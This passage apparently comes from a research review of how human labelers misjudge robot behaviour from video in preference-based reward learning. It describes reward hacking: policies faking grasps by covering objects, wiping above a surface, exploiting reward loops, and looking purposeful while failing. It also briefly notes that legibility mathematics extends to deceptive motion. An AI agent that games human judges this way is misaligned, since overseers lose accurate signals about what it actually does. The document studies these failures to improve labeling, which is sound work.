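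Touch matters more in a crowded scene. In *When Does Touch Matter?*, Jiang, Dominguez and Seita (2026) trained the same robot hand with different senses and had it pick a target out of clutter. It succeeded in 14 of 25 trials with vision alone and in 24 of 25 with touch and force sensing added. For a small ball in the open, both versions succeeded in 4 of 5 trials. For a small round target packed against the rim of a box, the hand succeeded in 1 of 5 trials with vision alone and in all 5 with the added senses. Without those senses, the robot often did not detect a bad grasp until the lift failed.

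Both studies tested machines, and a person might learn more from the same images. But the vision-only robot in Jiang and colleagues' study had two depth cameras, which is more than most labelers have. This suggests that a clip that ends before the lift gives labelers little basis for telling a firm grasp from a poor one. If the clip includes the lift, they can compare outcomes, and people are good at seeing whether an object rises with the hand.

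### How often labelers can't tell

Recent evidence on human labelers is more about clips they couldn't judge than clips that fooled them. In *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026), one person labeled 200 videos of robot attempts from public datasets as successes, failures or ambiguous. They marked 65 as ambiguous, nearly a third. Some of those may have been unclear for reasons unrelated to the camera, such as a vague instruction. But the count also leaves out videos that looked clear and weren't, because a viewer fooled by a false grasp records a success.

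When the software discards "can't tell" answers, the reward model still learns from scenes that mislead labelers, but not from scenes they know they can't judge.

People do much better at spotting contact in ordinary footage. In *WAtcher* (2026), two annotators labeled 300 randomly chosen stretches of robot video for hazards, without seeing the labels that fixed rules had produced from a log of contacts and object positions. They agreed with those labels 95.7% of the time. Most of the disagreements were about grazing contacts too weak to count under the rules. A separate set of 300 questions produced 8 disagreements, all over grazing contacts, and a third annotator sided with the rules each time. The annotators apparently had trouble deciding how much a light touch mattered.

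That is good evidence that viewers aren't helpless, but it comes from a random sample of footage, and a policy in training produces more of whatever earns reward. If labelers misjudge 4% of ordinary clips, and some of those errors favor an easy behavior over a hard one, the share of misleading clips can grow during training.

### Which tasks are most exposed

The predictions below are inferences from the geometry and from the experiments above. They apply to labels from one fixed camera.

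An agent can fake a grasp whenever the clip can end before the lift. Suppose 90% of viewers prefer a hand that covers the object to a hand far away from it, and viewers split evenly between a covering hand and a real grasp. Under the basic Bradley-Terry formula, covering the object scores ln(0.9 / 0.1), or about 2.2 points, higher than staying away, and a real grasp scores no higher than covering. Covering is also much easier, so the agent will probably discover it first by trial and error and then have no incentive to learn a real grasp. Telling labelers to reward only clips in which the object leaves the table should remove the false grasp's advantage.

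**Insertion** depends on small distances. A peg that stops 2 millimeters short of the bottom of its hole differs from a seated one by about 1 pixel in the example camera at 1 meter, and by almost nothing if the camera looks straight down the hole. VLM judges struggle here too. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 of them, and none scored above 60% on contact-heavy assembly, where guessing gives 50%.

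Labelers should have little trouble seeing larger misses, though. Bedi (2026), in *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?*, simulated insertions that the robot's own check had wrongly passed. A simple program that measured only the position and size of the manipulated object in the final image caught 94% of them, compared with 65% for a program that used the speeds of the robot's joints. In those failures the peg ended up away from the socket. The prediction is therefore about pegs that are almost in.

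A sponge wiping a table looks the same from many angles as one moving a few millimeters above it. If the image shows a stain disappearing, labelers can judge the result and ignore the contact. If the simulator doesn't draw dirt, they can judge only the motion, and an agent could earn full reward for moving the sponge through the air. Moving it through the air is also easier to learn, because friction doesn't disturb the motion.

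Labelers watching a single camera view can misjudge both near misses and light touches. When an arm passes 10 centimeters in front of a glass, the two overlap on the screen just as they would in a collision. A cautious labeler may penalize the pass, and the agent would learn to take detours around things it was never going to hit. But a light touch that doesn't move the glass looks like a miss. Viewers in Stüvel and colleagues' study tended to answer that there was no collision, so overlooking contact may be the more common error.

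Labels for pushing a box across a table or opening a drawer should be much more reliable. The object visibly moves only if the robot has made contact, and the movement is the goal.

### Adding a second view

A second camera can help if it views the scene from a sufficiently different angle. The gripper and object in the earlier example were 20 centimeters apart along the first camera's line of sight. If each is as wide from the side as from the front, a camera turned by an angle *θ* around them shows their centers about 20 × sin *θ* centimeters apart across the picture. They stop overlapping when that distance exceeds half their combined width, or 5.5 centimeters, which takes an angle of about 16 degrees. At 30 degrees, the gap between them is 4.5 centimeters. A second camera right next to the first would therefore show nearly the same illusion. With the cameras 90 degrees apart, the gripper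 and object can overlap in both pictures only if they are close together.

Labelers also have to use the second view. *World Action Agent* (2026) describes an AI agent that had front and side views of a pudding box. It judged that both fingers overlapped the sides of the box, although the side view showed the box off to one side, and the gripper closed on nothing. A person comparing two clips, each shown from two angles, has to watch four pictures in a second and a half and may likewise rely on the one easiest to read. In the CLIFT study, a single expert compared full runs from three cameras, but that is little evidence of how a hurried contractor would cope.

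In simulation, the software can store the robot's movements and choose a random camera position later, when it renders the clip. Each labeler still sees only one view, but the agent can't learn to hide the object behind its hand, because no single hand position blocks every camera's view. Labels will still occasionally be wrong, but the errors should be more random than systematic. A team with a real robot has to install the cameras beforehand.

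Some things stay hidden even with more camera views. A hand wrapped around a small object hides it from most directions, and grip force isn't visible from any direction. A labeler can therefore confirm that the fingers have reached a cup without knowing whether they will hold it.

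## How viewers read goals and effort into motion

A labeler who can't tell whether a robot's fingers will hold a cup may still be sure that the robot is trying to pick it up. People guess the goal of almost anything that moves in the right way, then use that guess to fill in what the picture leaves out. When the guess is wrong, the agent gets credit for something it wasn't doing.

### A film of three shapes

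In the classic demonstration, *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (Heider and Simmel, 1944), 34 students watched a silent film twice and were asked only to write down what happened. The film, about two and a half minutes long, showed a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc moving around a rectangle with a flap that opened like a door. All but one student described living beings, usually people, and 19 told a connected story. The exception wrote about shapes entering and leaving a rectangle, but she also called the large triangle "he" near the end.

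A second group of 36 viewers was told to treat the shapes as people, and they largely agreed on what those people were like. Of this group, 97% saw the large triangle as aggressive, and 92% thought the disc went into the house for safety or out of fear.

Those viewers weren't exactly mistaken, because Heider and Simmel had evidently staged a fight, an escape and a chase. The film run backward is more relevant to robots, since nobody had planned what its shapes would seem to do. Of the 44 people who watched it, 42 still saw human actions, but unlike viewers of the original film, they gave widely different accounts of what the shapes were trying to do. In one account, a prisoner escaped an executioner, and in another, parents quarreled over a child.

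Heider and Simmel also identified some of the cues viewers used. When two shapes moved one after the other, viewers tended to treat the one that moved first as the cause. When a shape and the door moved together, viewers always thought the shape was moving the door, because the door never moved by itself elsewhere in the film. This suggests that a labeler who sees a gripper travel alongside a rolling can will probably think the gripper is pushing it, even if the can is rolling because the table is tilted.

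### From the path to the goal

The film shows that people infer goals but not how they do it. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed that viewers expect others to take roughly efficient routes to whatever they want. On this account, viewers reverse the planning process, working back from the path they see to the goal that would make it sensible.

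Suppose a robot hand starts 50 centimeters from each of two cups, which stand 60 centimeters apart to its left and right. It moves 25 centimeters straight toward the left cup, then bends and goes straight to the right one. At any moment, the path's inefficiency for a given cup is

> extra distance = distance covered + shortest distance still to go − shortest distance from the start

If the viewer thinks both cups are equally likely at first, and each extra 10 centimeters divides a route's probability by *e* (about 2.7), then the odds between the cups depend only on the difference between their extra distances.

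| Position of the hand | Extra distance if the goal is the left cup | Extra distance if the goal is the right cup | Probability of the right cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the bend | 0 cm | 24 cm | 8% |
| Halfway from the bend to the right cup | 38 cm | 24 cm | 81% |
| At the right cup | 84 cm | 24 cm | More than 99% |

If a low barrier blocks the straight path to the right cup, so that the shortest route to it passes through the bend, then going through the bend adds no distance for either cup, and the viewer should be undecided. The same 25 centimeters of movement that were strong evidence for the left cup now favor neither. A labeler who can't see the barrier, perhaps because the camera is level with the table, will reason correctly but confidently infer the wrong goal.

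Baker and colleagues compared several versions of this idea, which differed in the kinds of goal the viewer considered possible, with people's judgments of figures moving through simple mazes. They found that people's inferences were approximately rational in this sense. An earlier paper by Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning*, tested judgments made while a path was still unfolding as well as judgments made looking back on it. A labeler has to judge a path that is still unfolding when the clip ends before the hand reaches its target.

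Viewers use effort to infer goals because taking a harder route makes sense only if the goal is worth the extra effort. A person who climbs a fence to reach an apple, ignoring a pear on the near side, presumably wants the apple more. By the same reasoning, a robot's strained, repeated reach would look like strong commitment to the target. But a policy early in training may not be planning a route to anything. Its movements are partly random, so viewers would be wrong to assume that they are efficient for some goal.

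Viewers may also infer less about goals from movement alone than the maze studies suggest. Rutkowska, Meyer and Hunnius (2021), in *Adults Do Not Distinguish Action Intentions Based on Movement Kinematics*, showed 30 adults natural scenes in which someone grasped an object either to drink or to put it somewhere else. They found only very weak evidence that viewers could distinguish the two intentions from the movement. Heider and Simmel had already argued that a motive can't be inferred from a movement alone. Their viewers thought the disc was hiding because a fight was going on outside. Labelers get much of this context from their instructions, which describe what the robot is supposed to be doing.

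### How directly a pursuer has to move

In *The Psychophysics of Chasing* (2009), Tao Gao, George Newman and Brian Scholl measured how far a path can stray before viewers stop seeing a goal in it. They showed people a crowd of moving discs in which one, the "wolf", might be pursuing another, the "sheep". They varied the largest angle by which the wolf's heading could differ from the direct line to the sheep. At 0 degrees the wolf always headed straight for the sheep, while at 30 degrees it could head anywhere in a 60-degree window centered on the sheep.

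Viewers detected the chase easily when the limit on how far the wolf's heading could stray from the direction of the sheep was 30 degrees or less. They did much worse at 60 degrees, although every step still brought the wolf closer to where the sheep was. If the headings are spread evenly over the permitted range, a pursuer approaches a stationary target at an average of sin(*θ*)/*θ* times its own speed, where *θ* is the limit in radians. That is 95% of full speed for a limit of 30 degrees, 83% for 60 degrees and 64% for 90 degrees. A pursuer can therefore close in at over 80% of its full speed and still be hard for viewers to detect.

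In another experiment, people steered the sheep themselves and tried not to get caught. They did well when the wolf came straight at them, because they could see which disc to avoid. They also did well when its heading varied so much that it hardly pursued them. They did worst when the heading varied by a moderate amount, because the wolf was still dangerous but no longer looked like a pursuer.

Most research on chasing has used simple pursuit by a computer program. *Realistic and complex visual chasing behaviors trigger the perception of intentionality* (Ji, Ward and Green, 2023) compared several pursuit strategies and found that viewers were best at picking out a pursuer that took the direct approach. They were worst at picking out one controlled by a person, even though it had the most genuine intention.

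This suggests that labelers will underrate agents whose useful movements are indirect. An arm that feels its way around clutter, or circles a part to find a better grip, may look aimless even while it makes steady progress. Labelers will see purpose in an arm that moves straight toward the part, even if it then knocks the part over.

### Motion that reveals its goal

Roboticists have used this kind of inference to design movements that help viewers recognize a robot's goal. In 2013, Anca Dragan, Kenton Lee and Siddhartha Srinivasa distinguished two properties that people often confuse. *Predictable* motion is what a viewer who knows the goal would expect, usually the efficient path. *Legible* motion lets a viewer who doesn't know the goal work it out early. They scored legibility by averaging the probability that a viewer would assign to the true goal at each moment, with more weight on early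 moments.

The two cups show why the properties conflict. The efficient path to the right cup is a straight line of 50 centimeters. After the first 10 centimeters, a viewer who follows the rule above gives the right cup a probability of 69%. If the hand instead moves 10 centimeters directly to the right, away from the left cup, before turning toward its target, the probability at that point is 77%, but the whole path is 9% longer. With 20 centimeters of sideways movement, the viewer reaches 91%, compared with 86% after 20 centimeters of the straight path, but the whole path is 22% longer, so the larger exaggeration adds less certainty per centimeter.

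Exaggerating a motion helps only up to a point. In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) had a program optimize legibility but limited how surprising the path could become. Within that limit, legibility improved significantly for untrained viewers. Beyond it, the motion confused people, and they became less confident that they knew what the robot intended.

In *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, Dragan (2015) reports that predictable and legible motion improved performance when a person and a robot worked on a task together, and increased people's trust and comfort. Dragan also extends the mathematics of legibility to deception, since a robot that can calculate which movement suggests its true goal can use the same method to suggest a false one.

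None of this work involved preference labels. But if labelers favor agents whose goal they can recognize early, training would push the policy toward the exaggerated path. That would suit a robot handing tools to a mechanic, but it would waste time and energy for a robot alone in a warehouse, where no one is watching. Labelers would have to know the target to avoid this, and even then they might find the wide swing more decisive than the straight reach.

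### Slow motion and apparent intent

The speed of a video can also change how deliberate an action looks. Eugene Caruso, Zachary Burns and Benjamin Converse tested this in *Slow Motion Increases Perceived Intent* (2016), partly with surveillance footage of a shooting. Chicago Booth Review's *CBR Briefing #64* reports that, on a scale from 0 to 100, viewers rated the time the shooter had to assess the situation at 55 at regular speed and 69 in slow motion. It also reports that when the researchers simulated juries from the viewers' answers, 39 in 1,000 juries agreed unanimously that the shooter intended to kill at regular speed, compared with 150 in 1,000 in slow motion.

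The nearly fourfold increase reflects a smaller effect on each viewer. If the juries had 12 members who judged independently, the chance that a single juror saw an intent to kill would have to rise only from about 76% to 85%, because the chance of a unanimous verdict is the single juror's chance raised to the 12th power.

Hüttner, Sperl and Schroeger (2023), in *Slow motion bias*, replicated the effect with four fouls from a basketball game. They fixed their plan and sample size of 40 people in advance. Quarter-speed playback raised ratings of intent by 0.48 standard deviations of the individual changes. If the changes are normally distributed, about 68% of people would give a higher rating in slow motion, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Among all 102 people who eventually took part, the effect was 0.28 standard deviations, or about 61%. Half-speed playback made no detectable difference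 in either sample.

Half the viewers saw a label with the playback speed on every clip. In the larger sample, these viewers gave lower ratings of intent overall, but slow motion raised their ratings just as much as everyone else's. Chicago Booth Review's *Slow-Motion Video Makes Juries More Likely to Convict* reports a similar finding by the original researchers: slow-motion viewers inferred more intent even when they knew how much time had really passed.

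Results from professional referees are less consistent. Spitz and colleagues (2018), in *The impact of video speed on the decision-making process of sports officials*, found that football referees chose harsher punishments after slow-motion replays. Mather and Breivik (2020), in *Is the perception of intent by association football officials influenced by video playback speed?*, objected that the 2016 paper's evidence from sport came from one clip of one tackle, judged by people recruited online. They had 80 elite English officials judge 60 incidents. The officials called 53.8% of the contacts deliberate in slow motion and 56.3% at normal speed, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Offenses that had earned a yellow card looked milder in slow motion and those that had earned a red card looked worse, so slow motion seems to have made the officials distinguish more sharply between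 the two.

Expertise may explain the difference, but the editing may too. Every clip in the 2020 experiment ran for 6 seconds, so the slow version contained only 1.5 seconds of play and left out most of the build-up. No one can say which speed leads viewers to the right answer because, as Hüttner and colleagues point out, there is no objective record of how intentional a foul was.

Slow motion probably does make movement look more purposeful to untrained viewers, but the effect is fairly small. It should matter little when both clips in a pair play at the same speed, since both will look more purposeful. Viewers in the basketball study missed fewer fouls in slow motion, so slowing clips may help labelers see more, but it might also lead them to read more purpose into an arm that is merely drifting.

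*How Do Object Shape, Semantic Cues, and Apparent Velocity Affect the Attribution* (2020) cites experiments in which animals, robots and animated figures seemed more likely to have minds when they moved at about human speed than when they moved faster or slower, so a robot that is itself slow, taking 20 seconds to reach for a cup, may look inert.

### Failures that look purposeful

These findings suggest that viewers will over-reward failures that look purposeful and under-reward competent behavior that does not look purposeful. This is an inference, since none of the experiments involved training an agent or asking viewers which of two behaviors was better. The size of the error should depend on what the clip contains.

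When a robot reaches quickly and smoothly for the wrong object, labelers who know the task will notice if the objects are far apart, but they can miss it if the objects are close together. Suppose the correct cup and the wrong one stand 6 centimeters apart, 50 centimeters from the hand. After the hand has moved 40 centimeters straight toward the wrong cup, the rule used above gives that cup a probability of only 53%. If the instructions have already led a viewer to expect the correct cup with odds of 9 to 1, the viewer will still be 89% sure that the robot is reaching for it. The direct path also makes the robot look competent. This misjudgment should largely disappear when the clip continues until the fingers close.

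Viewers may undervalue a robot that hesitates for good reason. A pause takes time, so it makes sense only if it achieves something, and viewers often can't see what it achieves. In Nakahara and colleagues' experiments, a robot that let go of a doubtful grip and tried again did much better than one that lifted every time. In a clip that ends before the lift, the better robot may appear to fumble. If 70% of viewers preferred the one that never let go, the basic Bradley-Terry formula would score the worse behavior ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 points, higher. Viewers will probably be more forgiving when they can see the reason for a pause, such as a person's hand crossing the table.

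Robots that only approach their target are probably the most common case in training, because approaching is easy to learn. Suppose an attempt lasts 10 seconds and a successful hand touches the object at 8 seconds. If the software cuts 1.5-second clips at random, about three-quarters of them end before the touch. In those clips, a reach that will succeed looks the same as one that will stop a centimeter short. A viewer who infers the goal will favor both over a hand that wanders, so the reward model will learn to reward approaching whether or not the hand reaches the object. People who evaluate whole robot tasks also seem to give credit for early reaching.

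Christiano and colleagues told contractors to judge only what the clip showed, which in effect meant ignoring inferred goals. It is uncertain whether people can do this. Heider and Simmel's first group had no reason to invent motives, but 33 of the 34 people in it described living beings.

A team could measure the error directly by pairing clumsy successes with smooth failures and comparing the labels with the simulator's log of what each attempt achieved. It could show each pair to two groups of labelers, with the clips ending before the outcome for one group and after it for the other. If both groups chose the clumsy success about equally often, the prediction would be wrong. If only the group that saw the longer clips chose it, longer clips would fix the problem. It would be worrying if labelers preferred the smooth failure even after seeing it fail.

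### Why guessing at goals also helps

Telling labelers to judge only results would remove the error of reading goals and effort into motion, but it would also discard most of the useful information in their judgments. Early in training, an agent almost never succeeds. If 1 clip in 200 shows a success, about 1% of random pairs contain exactly one success, so only about 7 of 700 comparisons would favor one clip and the rest would be ties. Labelers who also judge where an arm is heading, such as toward the cup or toward the wall, can give the reward model a useful preference in nearly every pair.

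These guesses are also often right. A hand that moves steadily toward a cup is usually closer to picking it up than one that doesn't, and a policy has to learn to approach before it can learn to grasp. In Knox and colleagues' study, the grid-game players' choices also seemed to depend on how well the moves served a known goal.

Viewers' guesses about whether a movement is purposeful are more useful early in training than later. When nearly every attempt fails, preferring movement that looks purposeful moves the policy in a useful direction with little risk. Once most attempts reach the object, nearly all of them look purposeful, so the preference no longer distinguishes good attempts from bad ones. It can still distinguish a smooth reach from a careful one, but that may be the wrong distinction to reward at that stage.

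## What viewers miss when they compare whole robot tasks

When a robot has had time to finish its task, viewers can judge both the outcome and the execution. The *outcome* is whether the robot met the goal at the end, such as whether the cup is standing on the shelf. *Execution quality* covers how the robot got there, including how many tries it needed, what it bumped or dropped, and how long it took. Two robots can both put the cup on the shelf even if one dropped it first and knocked over a vase.

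Such differences are common. *RoboGrade* (Navasardyan, Danielyan et al., 2026) collected 2,301 recordings of real robots from 23 sources. The robots succeeded in 58% of them, but 39% of those successes included a repeated attempt, a harmful event such as a collision or a spill, or both. In 61% of the failures, the robot completed part of the task, and in 91% of the failures, it ended up in a position where it could still have finished without help.

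Studies of how people compare robots' attempts at whole tasks are more direct evidence than experiments with dots and balls. But the researchers used people's judgments to rank policies or to check a scoring method, not to train a policy, so applying the results to training is still an inference.

### When two robots make equal progress

In *RoboArena*, Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) had evaluators at seven universities compare policies on real robot arms. A central server picks two policies at random and hides their identities from the evaluator. The evaluator arranges some objects, writes an instruction, and runs the policies one after the other from closely matched starting positions. The evaluator then gives each policy a progress score from 0 to 100, chooses the better one by their own criteria, and explains the choice in writing.

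They made 612 comparisons among seven policies. In 11% of them, the choice didn't match the scores, either because the scores were tied or because the evaluator preferred the policy with the lower score. In these examples, the scores were tied:

| What both robots did | Which one the evaluator preferred |
|---|---|
| Moved a mouse as instructed | The one that managed it on the first try. The other seemed to drop the mouse too early and had to pick it up again |
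| Picked up a cup and put it on the table | The one that then returned to its starting pose. The other kept grabbing the cup |
| Closed a drawer most of the way | The one that went straight for the drawer. The other "got distracted by the plastic food items" |
| Almost completed the task | The one that moved more decisively. The other got there "by chance after multiple attempts" |

These evaluators noticed retries and wasted movement. They also liked swift, confident motion, which fits the prediction that viewers reward behavior that looks purposeful. But the examples can only include events the evaluators noticed, and nobody counted the ones they missed.

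The evaluators also had advantages that most labelers lack. They work with robots, had set up each scene themselves, and watched one real robot at a time. Untrained people watching videos may well miss more.

### Brief retries and small accidents

In a test closer to ordinary labeling, RoboGrade had two annotators watch 200 pairs of recordings, with the same task and setup in each pair, and choose the better attempt. They agreed on 88% of the pairs.

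The researchers compared these choices with a score they calculated from separate labels for progress, harm and retries. The score matched the annotators' choices 80% of the time on average. If there were no ties, both annotators must have chosen against the score in about 14% of the pairs, slightly more than the 12% on which they disagreed. Measuring only how often the annotators agreed would not have revealed those cases.

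The researchers reviewed the mismatches and found that the annotators had sometimes overlooked brief retries or harmful events, but they didn't report how often. Some mismatches instead arose because the annotators also cared about speed, which the score leaves out.

Navasardyan and colleagues then compared their score with the verdicts of RoboArena's evaluators:

| Outcome of the two attempts | Evaluator's verdict | How often the score matched it |
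|---|---|---|
| One succeeded, one failed | One is better | 91% |
| Both failed | Tie | 85% |
| Both failed | One is better | 45% |
| Both succeeded | Tie | 35% |
| Both succeeded with equal progress scores | One is better | 70% |

The score mostly matched the evaluators' judgments when the outcomes differed. It matched them much less often when evaluators called two successes equivalent, mainly because it subtracted points for retries and minor harm. The evaluators may have missed these events, or seen them and thought they didn't matter. The difference is important for training because a clearer video might help only if the evaluators missed the events.

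Some evaluators counted a lift as a success even though the robot then dropped the object. RoboArena instructed evaluators to report the maximum progress a policy had made, so an evaluator who saw the drop could still give credit for the lift. Other evaluators gave credit for reaching toward the right object when neither robot had completed any part of the task.

One reviewer also ranked 10 to 15 attempts at each of three tasks, and always put successes above failures. Among the successes, higher rank correlated at 0.78 with fewer retries but only 0.27 with less harm. Among the failures, the correlation with less harm was slightly negative, at −0.17. One person's rankings are weak evidence of how labelers judge in general, but if others judge the same way, their labels will discourage retrying more than knocking things over.

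The event labels are not fully reliable either. GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, drafted them, and people reviewed only about half. These reviewers could see the model's answers. When they audited 400 recordings without a warning, they left 90% unchanged. For recordings with a warning, they kept the model's harm rating 82% of the time. Some events that the annotators seemed to overlook may therefore have been the model's mistakes, although the researchers' review of the mismatches makes that less of a worry.

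### Agreement about outcomes and agreement about quality

The three annotators in *R2S-Eval* all agreed on about four-fifths of the pairs in each of its two settings, but three people are less likely to agree than two. By RoboGrade's measure, which is agreement between two people, the figures are about 86% and 87%, almost the same as RoboGrade's 88%.

These averages probably overstate how well people agree about execution. In each setting, 67 of the 200 pairs compared a success with a failure, and those should be easy to judge. If the annotators were unanimous on all 67, they were unanimous on only 90 of the other 133 pairs in the first setting (about 68%) and 93 in the second (about 70%). Three people guessing would be unanimous 25% of the time.

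The instructions may also have raised agreement among annotators. Under these instructions, jerky or hesitant movement counted against a robot, so annotators didn't have to decide for themselves whether a pause was clumsy or careful. They also had to judge how well the robot controlled its force, which often can't be seen in a video. They could still agree on this if they all used the same visible cue, such as how smoothly the arm moved.

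### Watching two videos at once

Limited attention is one likely reason people overlook brief events. This is an inference, because none of these studies recorded where viewers were looking.

A viewer who switches between two side-by-side videos every 2 seconds will miss 25% of events that last one second and 38% of those that last half a second, even if a glimpse is always enough to notice an event. Under the same assumption, the viewer will miss nothing that lasts 2 seconds or more. So a viewer can easily miss a robot dropping a cup and quickly picking it up again, but is unlikely to miss a cup lying on the floor at the end. This would explain why viewers judge outcomes more reliably than execution. Viewers would miss less if they took the time to replay the videos.

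A minority of viewers who miss an event can change what the reward model learns. For example, one robot might finish quickly but knock over a bottle, while another is slower and hits nothing. If 40% of viewers miss the accident and choose the faster robot, and 70% of the rest choose the slower one, the slower robot gets only 42% of the votes. Under the basic Bradley-Terry formula, the reward model will score the faster robot ln(0.58 / 0.42), or about 0.32 points, higher.

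In RoboArena, the robots ran one after the other, so divided attention can't explain the verdicts. Evaluators had to remember the first attempt while watching the second, so they may have forgotten small events instead of missing them. A team could separate these causes by showing the same pairs of attempts side by side to one group and in sequence to another, then asking both groups what each robot had dropped or bumped. If viewers could list the accidents but still chose the robot that had more of them, neither attention nor memory would explain their choice.

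### Clips that end before the consequence

The viewers in these studies saw whole attempts, but preference training software often cuts an attempt into clips of a second or two, which can separate a mistake from its result.

Suppose a robot's elbow knocks a bottle, which rolls for one second and falls off the table. If the software cuts 1.5-second clips at random, only a third of the clips that show the knock also show the fall. If the bottle rolls for 1.5 seconds or more, no clip shows both. Labelers who see only the knock will see a slight bump that seems harmless. Those who see only the fall will see the arm already doing something else, and may penalize that instead.

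Showing the whole attempt solves this problem but makes brief events easier to miss, because the viewer has more to watch. Each verdict also takes longer, so a team gets fewer for the same money.

### Judging decisions instead of results

A viewer who sees the bottle rolling toward the edge doesn't have to wait for it to fall. People can judge a clip by where it is heading, and *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* argues that they do. It proposes that viewers prefer the clip with less regret (the smaller shortfall from the best decisions available), not the clip with more reward. When actions have predictable results,

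> regret = best total from the start − (reward collected in the clip + best total from the end)

Here "best total" means the reward that an agent would collect from that point on if it made no more mistakes.

An agent loses one point per step until it reaches a goal five steps away. In one clip it takes two steps toward the goal, and in another it takes two steps away, losing two points either way. The paper also describes two clips of a car near a brick wall. In one, the car is speeding toward the wall but hasn't hit it yet. In the other, it escapes a likely crash with only a scrape.

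| Clip | Reward collected | Best total from the start | Best total from the end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps toward the goal | −2 | −5 | −3 | 0 |
| Two steps away from the goal | −2 | −5 | −7 | 4 |
| Car speeds toward the wall | 0 | 0 | −100 | 100 |
| Car escapes with a scrape | −5 | −5 | 0 | 0 |

The first two clips have the same collected reward, so viewers who judge by reward should split evenly. If they judge by regret, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that 98% will choose the step toward the goal. Of the two car clips, the one that is about to end in a crash has the higher collected reward, but the escape has much lower regret.

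This account helps explain two of the RoboArena verdicts. The evaluator who marked down a robot for succeeding "by chance" was judging its decisions rather than its result. Giving credit for reaching toward the right object also makes sense, because a robot with its hand near the cup is more likely to finish the task, even though it has achieved nothing yet.

But the account assumes that viewers can tell good decisions from bad ones, and the paper acknowledges that they are worse at this when they know less about the task. Labelers also have to predict what will happen after the clip, and people can be wrong about that in the same direction, as the experiments on falling objects showed. Another problem is that the definition of regret values the end of a clip by what a perfect agent could do from there, not by what this agent will do. A hand hovering beside a cup therefore gets a good rating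 even if the policy has never managed to close the fingers.

### When the software adds up rewards anyway

Most reward models are still built on the assumption that viewers add up rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) showed in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* that if people actually judge by regret, such a model learns how far each action falls short of the best one available. The best action gets zero and every other action gets a negative number. If the model learned these values perfectly, the mistaken assumption would leave the best policies unchanged and make learning easier for the agent, because the reward for each step would already show whether the step was right.

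In practice, the learned numbers contain errors. Knox and colleagues found that the damage depends on loops, sequences of actions that end in the state where they began. If the errors give a loop a positive total, the agent can keep collecting reward by repeating it. A robot that gained more reward for lifting a cup than it lost for lowering it might do both forever and never put the cup away. The researchers tested this with computer-generated preferences in small artificial tasks, so it is unclear how often it happens with robots trained on human labels.

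Adding up rewards also hides whether finishing a task is worthwhile. If all the clips are the same length, a reward of −1 per step and a reward of +1 per step predict the same choices between clips. But the first makes the agent hurry to the goal, and the second makes it avoid the goal to keep collecting reward. Regret distinguishes the two because moving toward the goal is the right decision only under the first.

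One way to avoid the mismatch is to teach labelers to judge as the software assumes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did this successfully within a single task, but for one of the ways of judging, the training did not carry over when people switched to another task. The researchers suspect the training had tired people out. Labelers who move between many robots and tasks might have the same difficulty.

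### Asking for written reasons

For *RobotArena ∞*, Jangir, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected 8,749 comparisons through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Workers watched two simulated robots side by side and had to describe what each one did before choosing the better one or calling a tie. The researchers found that asking for written reasons made the labels more accurate, but they don't report by how much.

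Asking viewers to describe both attempts in writing plausibly helps, because they have to watch both and are more likely to replay a moment they missed. Writing could make them pay more attention even if the reasons they give are wrong. Viewers who judged the weight of lifted boxes, for example, seemed not to know which cue decided their choice. Asking for the description before the choice is probably better, because someone who has already chosen a winner may simply defend that choice.

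Workers also had to judge at least 8 of 10 pairs correctly in a quiz. Someone who chose a side at random would pass about 5% of the time, so the quiz excluded most careless workers. But Jangir and colleagues chose pairs with clear differences, so a worker who never noticed a brief retry could still pass. A team that cares about brief events could include quiz pairs that differ only in a quick drop or a light collision.

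### Labeling each event separately

Instead of asking which attempt was better overall, a team can ask what happened in each one. RoboGrade's labels record which steps of the task the robot completed, when each harmful event began and how serious it was, when each new attempt began, and whether a robot that failed could still have finished. The researchers combine the labels into a score from 0 to 5:

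> score = base − harm penalty − retry penalty − penalty for an unrecoverable failure

A completed task starts at 5 points, and an incomplete one starts at 4 times the share of steps completed. Minor harm lowers the score by 0.5 and severe harm by 2. One or two retries lower it by 0.5, and three or more by 1. A failure that the robot can't recover from lowers it by another point. A robot that drops a ring within reach, picks it up again and places all its rings therefore scores 4, after losing 0.5 for minor harm and 0.5 for the retry.

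Separate labels make it harder to overlook an event, because annotators have to look for it. In the hazard study described earlier, annotators who searched single stretches of video for dangerous events nearly always agreed with the simulator's log. That study used different footage, so it doesn't measure the gain over side-by-side comparison, but it suggests that people can find such events when asked to. A reward model could also use the labeled times to identify which moment to penalize, information that a single verdict on the whole attempt doesn't provide.

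To use the formula, a team must also decide how much each event matters. A robot that completes its task after severe harm and three retries gets 2 points, while one that completes three-quarters of the steps without an accident gets 3. The reviewer who ranked whole attempts always put success first, so they would have reversed that order. The right order depends on the job. A warehouse may tolerate a few broken boxes, but a hospital will probably prefer a robot that stops partway to one that finishes after hitting a patient.

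The RoboGrade team tested whether such scores are useful for training. They trained policies to imitate attempts selected from 1,926 simulated tries at putting an object in a basket. With the smallest training set, policies that imitated any successful attempt caused harm in 40.1% of test runs, compared with 31.9% for policies that imitated the highest-scoring attempts. Imitating the highest-scoring attempts also raised the success rate from 91.4% to 95.9%. With about four times as much data, the harm rates were much closer, at 32.5% and 30.4%.

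In that experiment, the simulator detected harm from contact forces and object positions. The result shows that accurate event labels can help, but it does not show that people can supply them from video. The best VLM the team tested recognized only about a third of the severe accidents. Even a careful human annotator will still miss a collision behind the robot's arm, or a grip that has cracked something inside a closed box.

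## When a visual error becomes a learned behavior

When a viewer misses a collision, the reward model gets one bad label. More has to go wrong before the robot learns anything from it. The argument that visual errors turn into behavior has three premises:

1. Some behaviors consistently look better to viewers than they are.
2. A reward model trained on those viewers' choices rewards the look.
3. The policy comes across such behaviors by trial and error.

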